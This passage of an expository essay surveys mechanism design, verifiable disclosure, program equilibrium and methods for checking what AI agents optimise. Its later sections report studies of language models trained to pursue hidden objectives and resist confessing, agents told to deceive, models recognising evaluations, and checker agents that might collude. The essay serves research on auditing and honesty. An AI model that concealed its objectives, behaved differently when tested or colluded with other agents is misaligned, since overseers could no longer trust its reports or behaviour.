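An online note, *Mechanism design for goal-seeking agents*, poses a harder problem. Several chatbots with different private rewards jointly write one side of a conversation. Could bidding on each reply lead every chatbot to reveal its true Q-values, the total future reward it expects after each possible reply? The note gives no answer. One obstacle is that a Q-value, unlike the fixed value of X to agent 1, depends on what the other chatbots will do later, and thus on the bidding rule itself.

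All of these mechanisms need an operator, and one that keeps the payments has a reason to lie. In the choice between X and Y, it could tell agent 1 that the others had valued Y at 4.9 and charge 4.9 instead of 4. Publishing the reports would expose this lie, but it would also reveal everyone's objectives, and the operator could still invent an extra participant. Gemp and colleagues give further reasons for having D3C's agents adjust their own incentives without a coordinator. A coordinator has to collect everyone's preferences again whenever they change, and the whole system stops if the coordinator fails.

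### Training one model on several parties' preferences

The same problem arises when several people or firms shape a single model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, labelers compare pairs of outputs, and training rewards the model for producing the kind they prefer. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) considers labelers who want different things and choose their answers to pull the model their way. It proves that one strategic labeler can make the result of an existing method almost arbitrarily bad. In the paper's example, the labeler exaggerates its interest in a feature that actually matters to nobody, and so gains influence over the features that do matter.

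Making honesty the best choice can reduce welfare here too. Kleine Buening and colleagues recast the training problem as an election and apply a version of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. They show that with k labelers, any strategy-proof training method achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the best possible average welfare, however much data it has.

They avoid this result by assuming that the model can adjust each feature of its behaviour independently of the others. Their method, which needs no payments, estimates each labeler's weight on every feature, takes the median for each feature, and picks the policy that does best under the most pessimistic weights consistent with the data. A labeler can still gain a little by lying, but the possible gain shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of comparisons per labeler, so a hundred times as many comparisons cut it about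 tenfold. The policy approaches the best one as labelers are added, provided the number of comparisons from each grows faster than the square of the number of labelers.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes each model by its expected effects on the people concerned and examines which ways of combining their preferences are strategy-proof. It also requires the method to follow the group's preference whenever everyone agrees. The methods it studies include voting separately on each issue and letting a randomly chosen person decide.

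Designers can aim for the highest total score again if they use payments. In *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (2024), each group submits a reward model, a program that scores outputs, and training maximises the sum of the scores. Without payments, groups usually gain by misreporting. For instance, a group can understate how much it likes a middling output so that the trained model produces its favourite more often.

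Rules can sometimes reward honesty with influence instead of money. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) considers platforms such as the navigation app Waze, which repeatedly collect feedback from contributors who compete for long-term influence or payment. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe an earlier method of this kind that gives more weight over time to labelers who prove accurate. This can discourage lies about facts, such as whether a road is blocked, but it is less clear what accuracy would mean for matters of taste.

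### Tests on language-model agents

A strategy-proof rule makes honesty the best choice, but people often fail to recognise this. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) tests whether language models recognise it. Five agents, acting for job seekers, students or parents, submitted rankings of five employers, schools or nurseries, and a fixed rule then matched the two sides. Hoshino and colleagues ran 100 trials for each combination of model (GPT-5.2 or Gemini 2.5 Flash) and preference set, of which there were five. All agents knew one another's preferences, which makes it easier to find any lie that would improve an agent's match.

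In deferred acceptance, applicants apply to their first choice, which provisionally keeps the applicant it ranks highest and rejects the rest. Rejected applicants then apply to their next choice. Being rejected doesn't hurt their chances there, so they do best by ranking their choices honestly. An efficiency-adjusted version of the rule produces better matches for applicants but is not strategy-proof. In random serial dictatorship, applicants choose in a random order. In top trading cycles, they in effect swap the places where they have priority.

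| Rule | Strategy-proof? | Honest rankings, language models | Honest rankings, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | Yes | 95% | about 55% |
| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance | No | 87% | about 70% |
| Random serial dictatorship | Yes | 99–100% | 40–60% |
| Top trading cycles | Yes | mostly 70–90% with Gemini | 56–96% |

The first two rows use similar preferences and instructions for models and people. The figures for people in the other rows come from differently designed experiments, so only large gaps are meaningful there. In the first three rows, the models were more honest than people, but they were not consistently more honest under strategy-proof rules. Gemini lied more often under top trading cycles, where lying can't help, than under the efficiency-adjusted rule, where it sometimes can. GPT-5.2 lied more often under the efficiency-adjusted rule.

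The "Boston" rule makes each round's acceptances final, so an applicant can waste its first choice on a place it won't get. Many agents misreported their preferences under this weaker rule, and those that did often got a better match. Under the efficiency-adjusted rule, misreporting seldom helped them.

Some of the agents' honesty may come from memory, because they named the rules and their dominant strategies in their reasoning, although the prompts had left both out. They might report less honestly under a new rule that no textbook describes. They were also honest about 4 percentage points less often when the same task was worded in terms of jobs instead of schools or nurseries.

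Standards for connecting agents, such as Google's Agent2Agent protocol, specify how agents find one another and exchange messages, but they don't ensure that the resulting deals are efficient or the reports honest. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) wrote classical procedures as message formats for such protocols, added a program that checks each message against the rules, and tested two small Llama models.

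In the auction, three agents had values such as 40, 65 and 90, and the winner paid the second-highest bid. The agent with the highest value won all 30 trials with each model. Llama 4 Scout always bid exactly its value, but Llama 3.1 8B did so in only one trial and otherwise bid between 75 and 100. These errors didn't change the price it paid, because any bid above 65 won at the same price. Against a rival that bid 95, however, a bid of 100 would have lost money because the price would have exceeded the agent's value. Monitoring only who won would not have revealed this difference between the models.

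The same models also divided two goods that they valued differently. Splitting both goods evenly would have produced 75% of the highest joint value. The deals they reached produced 75% and 76% in free conversation, and 78% and 83% with the formal procedure and the checker. In a third task, three agents had to divide up jobs, and they succeeded once in 24 attempts. The set-up mistakenly gave the agents the same strict formatting instructions in every condition, so this result is weak evidence about the procedures.

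The way agents are asked for their preferences can matter even if the rule's outcomes stay the same. People often misbid in sealed second-price auctions but do better when the price rises step by step and they only have to decide whether to stay in. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) extends this comparison to language-model agents, and also compares deferred acceptance with a version in which agents make one choice at a time. The revelation principle treats such versions as interchangeable because it assumes that agents never make mistakes.

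Agents can also respond correctly to an incentive that the designer overlooked. In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents reported how confident they were in their answers, and a system selected the most confident ones. When only selection counted, the same model with the same evidence reported confidence 0.218 higher than under neutral conditions, and 95.8% of the eligible agents crossed the cutoff for selection. Adding a Brier score, which penalises the squared error of a stated probability and so rewards honesty when it is the only incentive, reduced the increase to 0.070, but 51.6% still crossed the cutoff. Overstating a probability by 0.07 adds only 0.0049 to the expected penalty, so even a slight benefit from being selected outweighs it. VCG payments avoid this problem by charging agents for the change their reports make to the outcome.

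A more basic objection is that a language model may have no stable value to report. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that if an agent's preferences change with its prompt, some assignment of prompts makes a truthful report under VCG payments strictly worse than a false one. The theorem matters most when the preferences are the model's own. If the agent acts for a firm, the firm's value for the item doesn't depend on how the prompt is worded, and an agent that reports a different value is making a mistake that hurts the firm.

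## What can agents achieve if disclosures cannot be false?

The payments in the previous section are needed because an agent can declare anything. Suppose disclosures are verifiable, as with audited accounts, so agents can stay silent but cannot lie. Sometimes this is enough for others to learn everything an agent knows. In the first section's example, an agent whose payoff for defecting against a cooperator is only 2 will prove it so that others cooperate. The others can then infer that an agent that offers no proof has the other possible payoff, 5.

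### Unravelling

Suppose sellers offer machines whose quality is spread evenly between 0 and 10. Each seller knows the quality of its own machine and can prove it at no cost, and buyers pay whatever quality they expect. If no seller offered proof, buyers would pay 5 for every machine, so sellers with better machines would prove their quality to get more. The remaining machines would average 2.5, so their price would fall to 2.5. Sellers with machines between 2.5 and 5 would then gain from proof as well, which would lower the price of an unproven machine to 1.25. The same reasoning would lower it to 0.625, and so on towards zero. In equilibrium, every seller whose machine has a quality above 0 discloses it. Economists call this process unravelling, and Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each analysed it in 1981.

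*From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) divides the argument into two parts. First, full disclosure is an equilibrium because buyers can assume the worst about a silent seller, which makes silence unprofitable. Second, it is the only equilibrium outcome because any group of sellers that buyers cannot tell apart includes some that would gain by distinguishing themselves. The second part fails in many realistic settings.

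### Why agents may stay silent

Proof may cost something. If it costs 1 in the example above, sellers whose machines have quality below 2 stay silent and each get 1, the average quality in their group. A seller whose machine has quality of exactly 2 would also net 1 after paying for proof.

Buyers may also doubt whether a seller can prove anything. Suppose half the sellers have no proof, and buyers can't tell which half. The price of an unproven machine then settles at about 4.14, and any seller who has proof but a worse machine withholds it and passes as someone who has none. Owners of learning agents will be in a similar position while few of them can prove what their agents optimise. Another obstacle, which Ali and colleagues mention from earlier research, is that some people fail to draw conclusions from silence.

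Another problem arises if the other side has only a few possible responses. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (Shishkin, Titova and Zhang, 2026) gives an example in which quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a buyer takes the seller's most expensive package only if it expects a quality of at least ¾. Suppose the seller earns money only from that package. If every seller with a quality above ½ proves only that its quality is above ½, the expected quality is ¾ and the buyer takes the package. Sellers above ¾ have no reason to prove more, since they already make the sale. The buyer then takes the package twice as often as under full disclosure.

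Silence is also hard to interpret if the discloser's objective is unknown. In *Advisors with Hidden Motives*, Onuchic (2022) studies a buyer who does not know how much the seller gains from a sale. A silent seller may have a bad product that it wants to sell, or a good one that it would rather not sell.

Finally, full disclosure can give all the gains to the other side. A buyer that proves exactly what a good is worth to it will have to pay that much if the seller sets the price, so it gains nothing by disclosing. Ali and colleagues show that partial disclosure can do better. Suppose the buyer's value is spread evenly between 0 and 100, and the good costs the seller nothing. Without disclosure, the seller charges 50 and loses half its potential customers. If each buyer instead proves only which of the ranges 50–100, 25–50, 12.5–25 and so on contains its value, the seller's best price is the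 bottom of that range, so every buyer buys. The seller's expected revenue rises from 25 to about 33, and the buyer's expected gain rises from 12.5 to about 17. A buyer can't get a lower price by claiming a lower range, because it can't make a false claim. But this is only one of many equilibria, and in some of them the buyer gains nothing.

### A weak point that inspectors would find

DiGiovanni and Clifton focus mainly on information that exposes a weakness. In their example, two countries dispute a territory worth 1. Country 1 offers country 2 a share, and if country 2 refuses, they fight. Country 1 doesn't know whether country 2's army is weak or strong. Country 2 also has a weak point in one of two places, and country 1 could attack it by surprise whether or not there is a war. Inspectors assessing the army would also find the weak point.

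Suppose country 2 is equally likely to be weak or strong. It wins a war with probability 0.3 if it is weak and 0.7 if it is strong, and war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. Country 2 then expects 0.2 from war if it is weak and 0.6 if it is strong. Country 1 could offer 0.6, which country 2 would always accept, and keep 0.4. Or it could offer 0.2, which country 2 accepts only if it is weak. Country 1 would then keep 0.8 half the time and fight a strong army the other half, when its expected payoff is 0.2. The low offer therefore gives country 1 an average of 0.5, which is more than 0.4, so it makes that offer and risks war.

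In general, according to DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022), in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, country 1 makes the low offer if the probability that country 2 is strong is below

(p_S − p_W) / (p_S − p_W + c₁ + c₂),

where p_S and p_W are country 2's chances of winning if it is strong or weak, and c₁ and c₂ are the two sides' costs of war. With the numbers above, the threshold is ⅔.

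If a strong country 2 admitted inspectors, country 1 would raise its offer to 0.6, but it would also attack the weak point. If country 2 loses 0.15 in the attack, it ends up with 0.45, less than the 0.6 it expects from war. It therefore keeps the inspectors out, and war follows. Even a trivial weakness would have this effect, because the improved offer is worth no more to country 2 than war. Country 1 also can't conclude that a country without inspectors is weak, since a weak country 2 has the same reason to refuse them. Country 1 doesn't attack blindly, because in this model it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a correct one.

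Both countries would do better if country 2 could make inspection depend on country 1's promises. Suppose country 1 can bind itself not to attack the weak point, and to give country 2 a share of 0.65 if the inspectors find a strong army and 0.25 if they find a weak one. Country 2 admits the inspectors only after country 1 has made these binding commitments. The table compares the results when country 2 is strong.

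| What country 2 can do | Result | Country 1 gets | Country 2 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prove nothing | War | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Admit inspectors, who learn everything | It refuses, and war follows | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Prove its strength without revealing the weak point | Peace | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Admit inspectors only if country 1 has bound itself | Peace | 0.35 | 0.65 |

The third row shows that conditions are unnecessary if an agent can separate the harmless part of its information from the dangerous part. DiGiovanni and Clifton expect this separation to be difficult for some AI systems. An agent that has to share its source code or all the weights of a neural network to prove one fact may also reveal other facts that an opponent can exploit.

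### Disclosure on conditions

DiGiovanni and Clifton turn the last row of the table into a general scheme. Each agent learns its type and then submits a commitment device, which can examine the other agents' devices before it discloses or does anything. The agents have a target, a plan that specifies what each of them does for every combination of types. The device that supports the target follows three rules:

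- It discloses its agent's type to every agent that has submitted the agreed device, and to nobody else.
- If all the agents have submitted the agreed device, it plays its agent's part of the target.
- If one agent has submitted something else, it joins the remaining devices in holding that agent's payoff as low as they can.

Which targets can such devices support? The answer is a folk theorem, the usual name for a result showing that a wide range of outcomes can be equilibria. A set of payoffs is an equilibrium outcome of the device game if and only if it is feasible and interim individually rational. It is feasible if some joint plan, possibly a randomised one, produces it. It is interim individually rational if, for each agent j, the others have a punishment τ such that for every type tⱼ that j might have,

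xⱼ(tⱼ) ≥ max E[uⱼ(t, aⱼ, τ(t₋ⱼ))].

Here xⱼ(tⱼ) is what agent j expects from the target, and the right-hand side is the most j can expect from any action aⱼ while the others punish it. The others know one another's types, t₋ⱼ, and can base the punishment on them. "Interim" means that j knows only its own type.

If everyone submits the agreed device, all the types become known and the agents can carry out the target. If agent j alone submits something else, the other agents still disclose their types to one another but not to j. They can therefore coordinate the punishment, while j has to act without knowing their types. By the inequality above, j doesn't gain from this, so the payoffs are an equilibrium. If the inequality failed for some type of agent j, that type of agent could earn more by submitting a device that ignores the others and plays its best action, so the payoffs would not be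 an equilibrium.

The proof relies on withholding information from the agent that deviates. In an earlier scheme by Michael Peters and Balázs Szentes, devices disclose their agents' types unconditionally. A deviating agent can then exploit what it learns about the agents punishing it, so the scheme supports fewer outcomes.

The target doesn't have to be incentive compatible. Under the agreed terms, a weak country 2 gets 0.25 and a strong one gets 0.65, so if country 1 relied on declarations, a weak country 2 would declare itself strong. But the agreed device can disclose only the true type, so a weak country 2 can avoid disclosure only by submitting a different device, which leads to war and a payoff of 0.2. Françoise Forges proved a similar theorem in 2013 for devices that cannot verify types, and there the payoffs do have to be incentive compatible. Without verification, any peaceful settlement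 in the war example would have to give country 2 the same share, at least 0.6, whether it was weak or strong. Country 1 would then get at most 0.4, less than the 0.5 it expects from risking war. Verification also lets a buyer and seller avoid the inefficiency in the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem and trade whenever the buyer values the item more.

Conditional disclosure can also end wasteful contests. DiGiovanni and Clifton take an example from research on all-pay auctions, in which the highest bidder wins but everyone pays their bid. Two firms compete for a prize whose value to each is private and spread evenly between 0 and 1. In one equilibrium, neither firm discloses its value s, and each bids s²/2 and expects a payoff of s²/2. A firm with s = 0.8 therefore bids 0.32 and expects a payoff of 0.32. With conditional disclosure, the firms can compare their values before bidding. The firm with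 the higher value then bids a tiny amount and the other bids nothing, so a firm with s = 0.8 expects almost 0.64. This saves real resources if the bids represent lobbying effort, but if they are payments to a seller, the firms gain at the seller's expense.

### Programs that read one another

If two devices each wait to see what the other will do, neither reaches a decision. The agreed device avoids this by checking only whether the others are the same device. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, showed that computer programs can make this check, because a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, trace the idea to a 1988 article by J. V. Howard.

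A program equilibrium is a set of programs such that no owner gains by submitting a different one. An example is the pair of programs in the first section that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves. Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem for games without private information. In these games, a program equilibrium can produce any outcome of independent, possibly randomised strategies that gives each player at least the amount the others could hold it to. That amount is 1 in the first section's Prisoner's Dilemma, so the theorem covers mutual cooperation, but also an outcome in which agent 2 always cooperates and agent 1 cooperates only 40% of the time. Agent 1 then gets 4.2 on average and agent 2 gets 1.2.

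Conditional commitments existed long before software. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives legal contracts and promises to match competitors' prices as examples. If all the sellers in a market promise to match prices, charging the monopoly price can become a dominant strategy for each of them, which is efficient for the sellers but not for their customers.

Requiring an exact copy makes cooperation fragile. If two firms write their programs separately, a renamed variable is enough to cause mutual defection. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposes a program that responds to what the other program does instead of how it is written. With a small probability ε, it cooperates immediately. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies the result. When two such programs play each other, each simulation can start another, but the chain has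 probability ε of ending at every level. With ε = 0.05, it ends after 20 levels on average. The last program in the chain cooperates and every earlier one copies it, so both cooperate. Against this program, one that always defects gets cooperation only 5% of the time and has an average payoff of 1.2, well below the 3 from mutual cooperation. Oesterheld compares the program to tit-for-tat, with the simulation in place of the previous round.

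Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, study a program that searches for a proof, up to a certain length, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects if it finds none. When two copies meet, both find a proof and cooperate if the length limit is high enough, even though the reasoning looks circular. No opponent can exploit the program, because it cooperates only when it has proof that the opponent will too. The researchers also simulated populations of eight competing programs in which the more successful ones spread, and every population they sampled ended in full cooperation.

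### A program for conditional disclosure

With private information, an agent may be unable to work out its part of the target until it knows the other agents' types. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore extend Oesterheld's program so that it can run in two modes, one to decide on disclosure and the other to choose an action. In a game between two agents, it works roughly as follows:

1. In disclosure mode, the program simulates both modes of the other program. It discloses its agent's type if the other program discloses too and then plays either its part of the target or the agreed punishment.
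2. In action mode, it first checks whether the other program discloses. If so, it simulates the other's action and plays its own part of the target if the other does the same. Otherwise it punishes.
3. Every level of simulation has its own random number between 0 and 1, shared by all the programs at that level. If the number is below ε, disclosure mode discloses immediately. Action mode plays the target as soon as it has confirmed that the other program discloses.

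The third rule prevents infinite regress. Eventually, the random numbers at two successive levels both fall below ε, and the simulations stop. To guarantee this, action mode also ends its check on the other program early if the next level's number is below ε. The programs at the end of the chain disclose and play the target, those one level up detect this and do the same, and so on back to the real decision. Two copies of the program therefore always reach the target.

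The random numbers have to be shared because each simulation can start two more. If every simulation drew its own number, the process would stop only if exponentially many of these numbers were small at once. The programs must also be unable to detect which level of simulation they are on. Otherwise, a program could cooperate when simulated and defect when the decision was real.

Unconditional disclosure makes the program slightly exploitable. An agent that deviates may escape punishment if either of the first two random numbers is below ε. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that its expected gain is at most

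δ = ū[(1 − ε)⁻² − 1],

where ū is the highest payoff any player can get in the game. If ū is 5, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the bound is 0.54 for ε = 0.05 and 0.10 for ε = 0.01. The program also occasionally punishes another that would have cooperated, because it cuts some simulations short.

The theorem guarantees that the programs finish, but not that they finish in a reasonable time. A smaller ε makes the program safer but slower. On average, it takes (1 + ε)/ε² levels to get two successive numbers below ε, which is 420 levels for ε = 0.05 and 10,100 for ε = 0.01. If the number of simulations doubles at each level, no computer could run all of them, so a practical version would have to recognise repeated simulations and reuse their results.

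### What the scheme assumes

DiGiovanni and Clifton present their scheme as an ideal, and wrote in 2023 that neither human institutions nor AI systems had the transparency and ability to commit that it requires. Several of its assumptions concern what the agents share before they begin, including a random signal that they all trust. They need this signal both to coordinate randomised plans and to stop the simulations. A public source of randomness could coordinate the plans, but stopping the simulations requires a signal that follows them level by level.

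The theorem also assumes a common prior, meaning that all agents start with the same beliefs about how likely each type is. Without one, an agent may expect milder punishment than the others do and reject a target that the others consider acceptable. The agents must also agree on the target beforehand, since devices built for different targets treat each other as deviators.

Source code can also reveal the type it is supposed to protect. If a purchasing program contains the line "maximum price: 150", a supplier that reads the program to check its commitments learns the maximum before committing to anything. Agents can avoid this by putting private information in a separate module and showing only the rest. DiGiovanni and Clifton also suggest that the agents place copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies can read each other's full code but cannot act on the outside world. The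 copies report only what the commitment devices decide. If a copy tries to pass on anything that another agent's device has refused to disclose, the box deletes its contents.

Most fundamentally, agents must be able to read one another's commitments. Duclaux and colleagues examine what happens when agents can read them only in part. Suppose each player could replace its program with one that behaves differently but looks the same to its opponent. The opponent can't respond to a change it doesn't notice, so each player can deviate as freely as if it had shown no program. They prove that program equilibria without randomisation then have the same outcomes as those of the original game, which means mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In their experiments with the eight programs, cooperation generally increased as the programs received more information about one another. They also caution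 that AI agents whose job is to check one another might use the same information to collude.

Language models make it easier to read commitments not written in a standard form. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses them as approximate interpreters of other agents' policies. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, models read the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and predicted whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against a strategy that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names and 84% when they scrambled every name in the code. Models were less accurate on strategies that involved chance.

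The same researchers also had a language model, Kimi K2, write programs for repeated matches in which it could read its opponent's previous program. The copies instructed to deceive their opponents where this would help sometimes wrote code that seemed designed to mislead, but they didn't score much higher than their opponents. All these programs were in Python, which people can read. A trained agent's commitments may instead be implicit in a neural network's weights, and DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that independently trained agents could understand such commitments unless their developers had coordinated.

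## Can one agent check what another is really optimising?

The devices in the previous section disclose an agent's true type, but a trained neural network has no entry for its type that a device could read. It is made up of as many as billions of numbers, none of them labelled as a payoff. Someone who wants to verify such an agent's objective could be asking about any of four things.

Suppose a firm trains a purchasing agent by rewarding it for every dollar it saves. In training, the cheapest deals were also the quickest, so the agent may have learned to close deals quickly. The firm then tells the agent to pay no more than $120, although the firm would pay up to $150.

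| What a supplier might check | In the example | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| The training loss | A reward for every dollar saved | Training code and records |
| The instructions | "Pay no more than 120" | The agent's prompt |
| The goal the trained model pursues | Saving money, or perhaps closing deals quickly | The model's behaviour, its internal activity and its own reports |
| The principal's interest | Buying at any price up to 150 | Outside the agent |

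These can all differ, so proof of one is weak evidence about the others. If the principal has really given the agent an objective that doesn't match the principal's own interest, inspecting the agent cannot reveal that interest. The trained model's goal is a fact about the agent, but it is the hardest of the other three to establish.

### Inferring an objective from behaviour

Suppose an agent plays long repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas with the payoffs from the first section. It cooperates with partners that cooperate and defects against those that defect. The agent may be selfish and cooperate only because defecting would cost it the partner's cooperation later. Or it may value mutual cooperation at 6 instead of 3, and so prefer to cooperate with a cooperator even if they will never meet again. As long as matches end without warning, both objectives lead to the same moves. If someone announces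 that the next round is the last, the selfish agent defects to get 5 instead of 3, while the other agent still cooperates because it prefers 6 to 5.

Watching more ordinary matches would not help, because the two objectives disagree only about a situation that never occurs in those matches. Some reward functions even fit every possible behaviour. For example, if an agent gets the same reward whatever happens, all policies are equally good.

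An inspector can try to tell the candidate objectives apart by creating unusual situations, such as an announced last round. Duclaux and colleagues point out that if an inspector sees only how a program behaves on certain test inputs, its owner can make it behave differently on all other inputs without the inspector noticing. Tests therefore deter opportunism only if the agent cannot tell them from real encounters, and some language models can recognise an evaluation.

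An agent might not need to identify its partner's objective if it could learn to cooperate without doing so. *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate* (Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok, 2024) studies an outsider trying to learn to cooperate with members of an existing population. The members are no-regret learners that play repeated two-player games, and each knows only its own payoffs. When two members play each other, they do about as well as in some Nash equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both players.

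Knowing this much about the members is not enough for the outsider. They may open each match with a "handshake", a sequence of k moves that tells the partner which payoffs they have. If the outsider gets the handshake wrong, its partner falls back on cautious no-regret learning and may never reveal its payoffs, and cooperation can fail completely. With N actions, there are N²ᵏ possible pairs of handshakes. In the worst case that Loftin and colleagues construct, an outsider that has seen M of these pairs fails with probability

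(1 − 1/Nᵏ)(1 − M/N²ᵏ).

With two actions and five-move handshakes, there are 1,024 pairs. An outsider that has seen half of them fails 48% of the time, and it must see 919 to fail less than 10% of the time. With ten-move handshakes, there are more than a million pairs.

Loftin and colleagues also propose a method that needs much less data than learning to imitate a member for a whole match. The outsider imitates a member only for the opening rounds, until the two players have settled into a good pattern. It then commits to a fixed strategy, chosen so that the partner's best reply earns the partner at least as much, on average, as that pattern did. Since the partner is a no-regret learner, it will learn to reply about that well.

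The amount of data needed now grows exponentially with the length of the opening instead of the length of the match. With two actions, ten possible types and an opening of five rounds, the guarantee still requires about 200 million recorded matches to keep the error from imperfect imitation below 0.1. This is an upper bound, and many populations may require far fewer matches.

The recorded matches include the players' true payoffs, so the method assumes access to the information an outsider would most like to find out. Its standard of cooperation is also low. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium of the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, so two members that always defect against each other count as successful.

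### Auditing a model

An auditor with access to a model can question it, run it in unusual ways and examine its internal activity. In a 2025 exercise, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in its reward and conceal that it did so. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the hidden objective.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, automated such audits so that they could repeat them many times. They trained 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to researchers at the AI company Anthropic. Half the versions learned their behaviour from sample conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained each version not to confess, using one of two methods.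 Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each version and submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right.

When the investigator could only chat with the model, 35.5% of audits succeeded. The most effective tool raised this to 58.0%. It used another model to write the beginnings of many different texts, which the audited model then continued as plain text instead of answering as an assistant. Tools that read or altered the model's internal activity were less effective. One of them, which pushed the model's activity in a direction associated with honesty, lowered the success rate to 22.3%. It often made models admit to faults they did not have, and the investigator wasted effort on these.

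Audit success also depended on how the model had learned to hide its behaviour. The hardest versions to audit had learned from sample conversations and then received the stronger training against confession. Audits of these versions succeeded 22.2% of the time on average, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

At such rates, an audit that finds nothing is only mildly reassuring. Suppose one agent in ten has a hidden objective, and an audit detects 58% of them with no false alarms. A clean audit then lowers the probability that an agent has a hidden objective from 10% to about 4.5%. With a detection rate of 22%, the probability falls only to 8%. A real auditor would also have to decide whether there is anything to find, whereas this investigator knew that every model had something hidden.

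Other features of the experiment also make it hard to say how real audits would compare. Sheshadri and colleagues caution that behaviours implanted by narrow training may be easier to find than those that develop by accident. However, the investigator was a small model that used its tools poorly. In two-thirds of the runs with a tool that required it to write the text openings itself, it never tried the tool. A more capable investigator might do much better.

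Rival firms would have to agree on access before auditing each other's models. Examining a model's internal activity requires its weights, and a negotiating partner normally cannot even make the model continue plain text. A third party could carry out the audit, but both firms would have to trust its competence and discretion.

### Training a model to report its objective

Another approach is to train the agent to answer honestly and then ask about its objective. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges about school-level facts. In half of them, the model first gave a wrong answer. The user then asked whether the answer was true, and the model always replied honestly. None of these exchanges mentioned objectives.

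Li and colleagues then gave the model ordinary tasks, with instructions to pursue a second objective and keep it secret. In one task it had to book flights for conference visitors, and its secret objective was to book only American Airlines, even though this cost far more. When asked directly, the original model always denied having a secret objective. The retrained model almost always admitted it, and falsely confessed in at most 1% of cases where it had none. Its F1 score, which combines the share of secret objectives admitted with the share of confessions that were true, was 0.98 out of 1, compared with 0 for the original model.

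Further questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the details of the secret objective, depending on the task, and none from the original model. The researchers also gave the model a cover story to tell if it came under suspicion, but in three of the four tasks this made no difference to how much it revealed.

The effect depended on the model learning to make the mistakes that it then admitted. When Li and colleagues trained the model only to admit mistakes that they had written into the conversation, it no longer revealed any details of its secret objectives. The effect also depended on the admissions matching what the model believed. On hard questions that the model consistently got wrong, training it to give the objectively correct verdict on its answers removed most of the benefit.

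The training made the model more candid, but it pursued its secret objectives as successfully as before. It also became somewhat less obedient, following the operator's instructions over a user's conflicting request 61% of the time, down from 72%. Confessing in these tests meant disobeying an instruction, so some of the apparent honesty may be disobedience, although Li and colleagues doubt that this is the main explanation.

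These experiments show that a model can be made to reveal its instructions, but not that it would reveal a goal it had acquired in training. Li and colleagues note that a model may pursue such a goal without being able to describe it.

Models can sometimes describe their learned behaviours correctly without special training, but not reliably. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes a method for getting them to report these behaviours, and *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) sets out the general procedure. Researchers make many variants of a base model with weights θ₀ by training it further. Variant i has weights θ₀ + τᵢ, where τᵢ is the change from that training. Because the researchers know how each variant's behaviour changed, they can train an add-on module, the adapter, that makes any of the variants answer questions about its own change.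 They then attach the same adapter to a variant that was not used to train it.

The adapter thus helps a model describe how it differs from a known starting point, but not its whole objective. An auditor needs a set of variants of the same base model to train the adapter, and the model's weights to attach it. Firms that build on different base models would need separate adapters.

Owners may not want agents that are honest about their objectives. A purchasing agent that answers every question about its instructions will tell the supplier its price ceiling. Owners also have little reason to pay for training that would expose their own misreports, and could instead train the agent to report a harmless objective that it doesn't have. An agent's self-report is therefore more credible if someone other than the owner controls the training meant to make the agent honest.

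### Reading code and strategies

Agents can sometimes avoid having to check one another's objectives by showing how they will act. The language models in the previous section that read strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma only had to work out how each strategy would behave, not what its author wanted.

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* also tested copies of Kimi K2 with different objectives. The researchers allowed some copies to use deception, told others only to maximise their payoff, and told others to maximise it without deceiving or exploiting anyone. The deceptive agents attempted exploitation most often, while the cooperative agents mostly wrote defences. A language-model judge classified the strategies after reading each agent's code and its private description of its strategy. Opponents never saw the descriptions, so the experiment does not show that they could have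 recognised a deceptive agent from its code.

Open code did not reliably eliminate deception either. The researchers used the payoffs to simulate a population in which the more successful types spread. In the Coin Game, the plain payoff maximisers took over. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, populations of cooperative agents and populations of deceptive agents were both stable.

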